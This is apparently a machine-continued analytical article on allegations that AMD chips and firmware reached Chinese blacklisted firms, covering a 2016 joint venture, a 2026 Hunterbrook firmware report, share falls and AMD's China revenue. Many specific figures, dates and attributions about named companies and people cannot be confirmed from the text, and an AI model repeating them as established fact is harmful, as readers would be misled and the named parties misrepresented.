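SemiAnalysis has a laboratory for taking chips apart, so it could have tested part of Patel's claim by buying a Chinese board with a ZU47DR on it and publishing the chip's date and lot code. Patel would still have needed AMD's records or a witness to learn who sold the chip to the board maker.

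His expertise in the law is less obvious. He studied data analytics, risk management and legal studies at the University of Georgia, and has written about how export controls affect the Chinese chip industry. That work requires a good understanding of how the rules affect supply, but it doesn't make him an authority on what BIS must prove a seller knew, let alone on the constitutional meaning of "enemies". The biography in SemiAnalysis' *Dylan Patel* mentions no legal qualification.

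### The joint venture of 2016

AMD's critics can point to a much larger transfer of technology than a few boxes of radio chips. In 2016 AMD agreed to license designs for x86 processors to joint ventures with the Chinese company THATIC, for $293 million plus royalties. Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors. The Chinese side included the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and, through subsidiaries, the supercomputer maker Sugon. The project produced a line of processors for the Chinese market.

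In June 2019, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that AMD had given China the "keys to the kingdom". Pentagon officials had tried to get AMD to submit the deal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. AMD refused, arguing that the committee had no authority over joint ventures. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* summarises the report and AMD's reply.

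AMD said the story contained factual errors. In the part of its statement that Slashdot reproduces, the company said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce Departments starting in 2015 and had taken steps to stop its partners from misusing or reverse engineering the designs. It also said no agency had objected. That last claim doesn't necessarily contradict the newspaper, since officials could have pressed for a formal review without formally objecting to the deal.

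The Commerce Department had just put the venture on the Entity List, saying that Sugon was acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. The listing restricted future dealings with the venture, but it wasn't a finding that AMD had broken the law in 2016. Su had already said that AMD wasn't licensing any newer designs to the venture.

This episode weakens one possible defence of AMD, that it would never put sales to China ahead of American officials' security concerns, because it went ahead with a deal that some of those officials wanted to examine further. But AMD negotiated openly with partners it could name and told the government about the deal beforehand. A secret, unlicensed trade in ZU47DRs would be very different. AMD also didn't own Xilinx until 2022, so the staff who sold radio chips in 2016 didn't work for AMD.

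### AMD's firmware at a blacklisted company

On 19 November 2026, Hunterbrook Media published its investigation of AMD's business in China. The main finding concerned IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker that the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List in March 2025. Hunterbrook's reporters downloaded IEIT's software updates and found that they contained AMD firmware, the built-in code that starts a server. IEIT had used at least six newer versions of the firmware since it was listed, most recently in an update of 19 October.

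Freedom Bunker reports that an IEIT update from October 2025 fixed a flaw that AMD didn't announce until the following February. This suggests that somebody had early access to AMD's code. Chipmakers often give server makers a fix before announcing the flaw, so that attackers can't exploit it in the meantime. IEIT therefore probably got the code from AMD or from a company that AMD supplied, directly or through others.

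Hunterbrook found nearly identical firmware on the public download pages of three companies that weren't on the Entity List: Maginfra in China, Kaytus in Singapore and Aivres in California. Kaytus's accounts name IEIT as its ultimate parent. Aivres used to be called Inspur Systems, and IEIT listed it as a subsidiary in 2022. A later legal dispute over Aivres's ownership was settled without a court ruling on who owned it, according to China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026).

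AMD could have lawfully sent its firmware to one of those three companies, which could then have passed it to IEIT. IEIT could also have downloaded it like anyone else. US export rules generally don't cover software that its owner has made freely available to the public, so the download might not have needed a licence. Hunterbrook said that its records "don't establish on their own a violation of export laws" and that it didn't know how IEIT had obtained the code.

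AMD replied that the report misrepresented its business. That was vaguer than its earlier answer about the ZU47DR, in which it denied making any direct sale or shipment. Reuters could not independently verify Hunterbrook's report.

In both the firmware case and Puzhi's, AMD's marketing staff dealt with a business, or at least with its product, that AMD's export staff had good reason to look at closely. In the firmware case, AMD's website lists Aivres among the makers of servers that use its AI chips, and Aivres sponsored an AMD conference in 2026. In Puzhi's, AMD's name appeared on the promotion that included the P047. The evidence against AMD differs, though, because a ZU47DR has markings that may lead back to a particular sale, while a copy of a firmware file may look the same whoever supplied it.

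### What the fall in the shares means

Hunterbrook's affiliated fund had bet against AMD while holding shares in comparable companies, so it would make money if AMD did worse than those companies, even if the whole industry rose. This gave Hunterbrook a reason to choose the most damaging interpretation of its findings. But the files are in IEIT's updates, where other people could look for them.

Some of AMD's defenders had interests too. The television commentator Jim Cramer called the report a "hitjob" and said he planned to buy AMD shares for his charitable trust, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Down 5% In Premarket Today?*. Cramer also admires Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, which he has called "the Bible".

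AMD's shares fell 7.7% on the day of the report and 13.25% the next day, closing at $424.54. These falls don't show how investors judged the evidence, because chip shares in general were falling and new restrictions on AI-chip exports took effect the day Hunterbrook published. AMD's price had also been very volatile during a leadership crisis at Nvidia, dropping 10.8% early on 13 November, six days before the report.

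### How much AMD had to lose

AMD billed customers in China and Hong Kong $7.75 billion in 2025, or 22.4% of its revenue. The figure reflects where AMD sent its invoices, and the products may have ended up elsewhere. It also includes many products that need no licence for China.

Sales of the ZU47DR at Patel's price would be a tiny part of such a total. If AMD had sold 10,000 of them in China at $1,000 each, it would have taken in $10 million, about 0.13% of what it billed there. It would also have risked its relations with BIS, which it depends on for much more valuable sales. When the government began requiring licences for AMD's MI308, an AI chip, in April 2025, the company took about $800 million in charges, some of which it later reversed, according to PolicyRisk.

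This makes it unlikely that AMD's senior managers decided to sell the chips illegally. It is weaker evidence about a regional sales team, for whom a few million dollars might decide whether they meet a target. Cadence's guilty plea shows that employees of a Chinese subsidiary can do serious damage for sales that are small relative to the company's revenue.

AMD's other income from companies on the Entity List doesn't help Patel's case much either. Hunterbrook traced $67 million of AMD's 2025 licensing income to two ventures from the 2016 deal. That was about 0.2% of AMD's revenue, and the list restricts exports to those companies, not payments from them.

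AMD's manufacturing in China may be more relevant. Two ventures majority-owned by China's Tongfu Microelectronics do most of AMD's assembly, testing and packaging, including at a plant in Suzhou, near Shanghai. If AMD had the ZU47DR packaged there, rejected or stolen chips could have reached a Shanghai broker without any customer reselling them. It is unclear where AMD has the chip packaged, and there is no public evidence of such a leak.

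### What the record could prove

In an American criminal trial, prosecutors generally can't use a defendant's past conduct to argue that the defendant probably did the same thing again, but they can sometimes use it to show what the defendant knew. AMD's past would be more useful for that purpose, because by 2024 the Senate's findings about AMD chips in Russian weapons had put the company on notice that its products could pass through several resellers to a forbidden buyer.

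Such a warning is too general to show what anyone at AMD knew about a particular order of ZU47DRs. Lambda Research's own documents named the final customer, but neither Patel nor Hunterbrook has published anything comparable about AMD and Puzhi.
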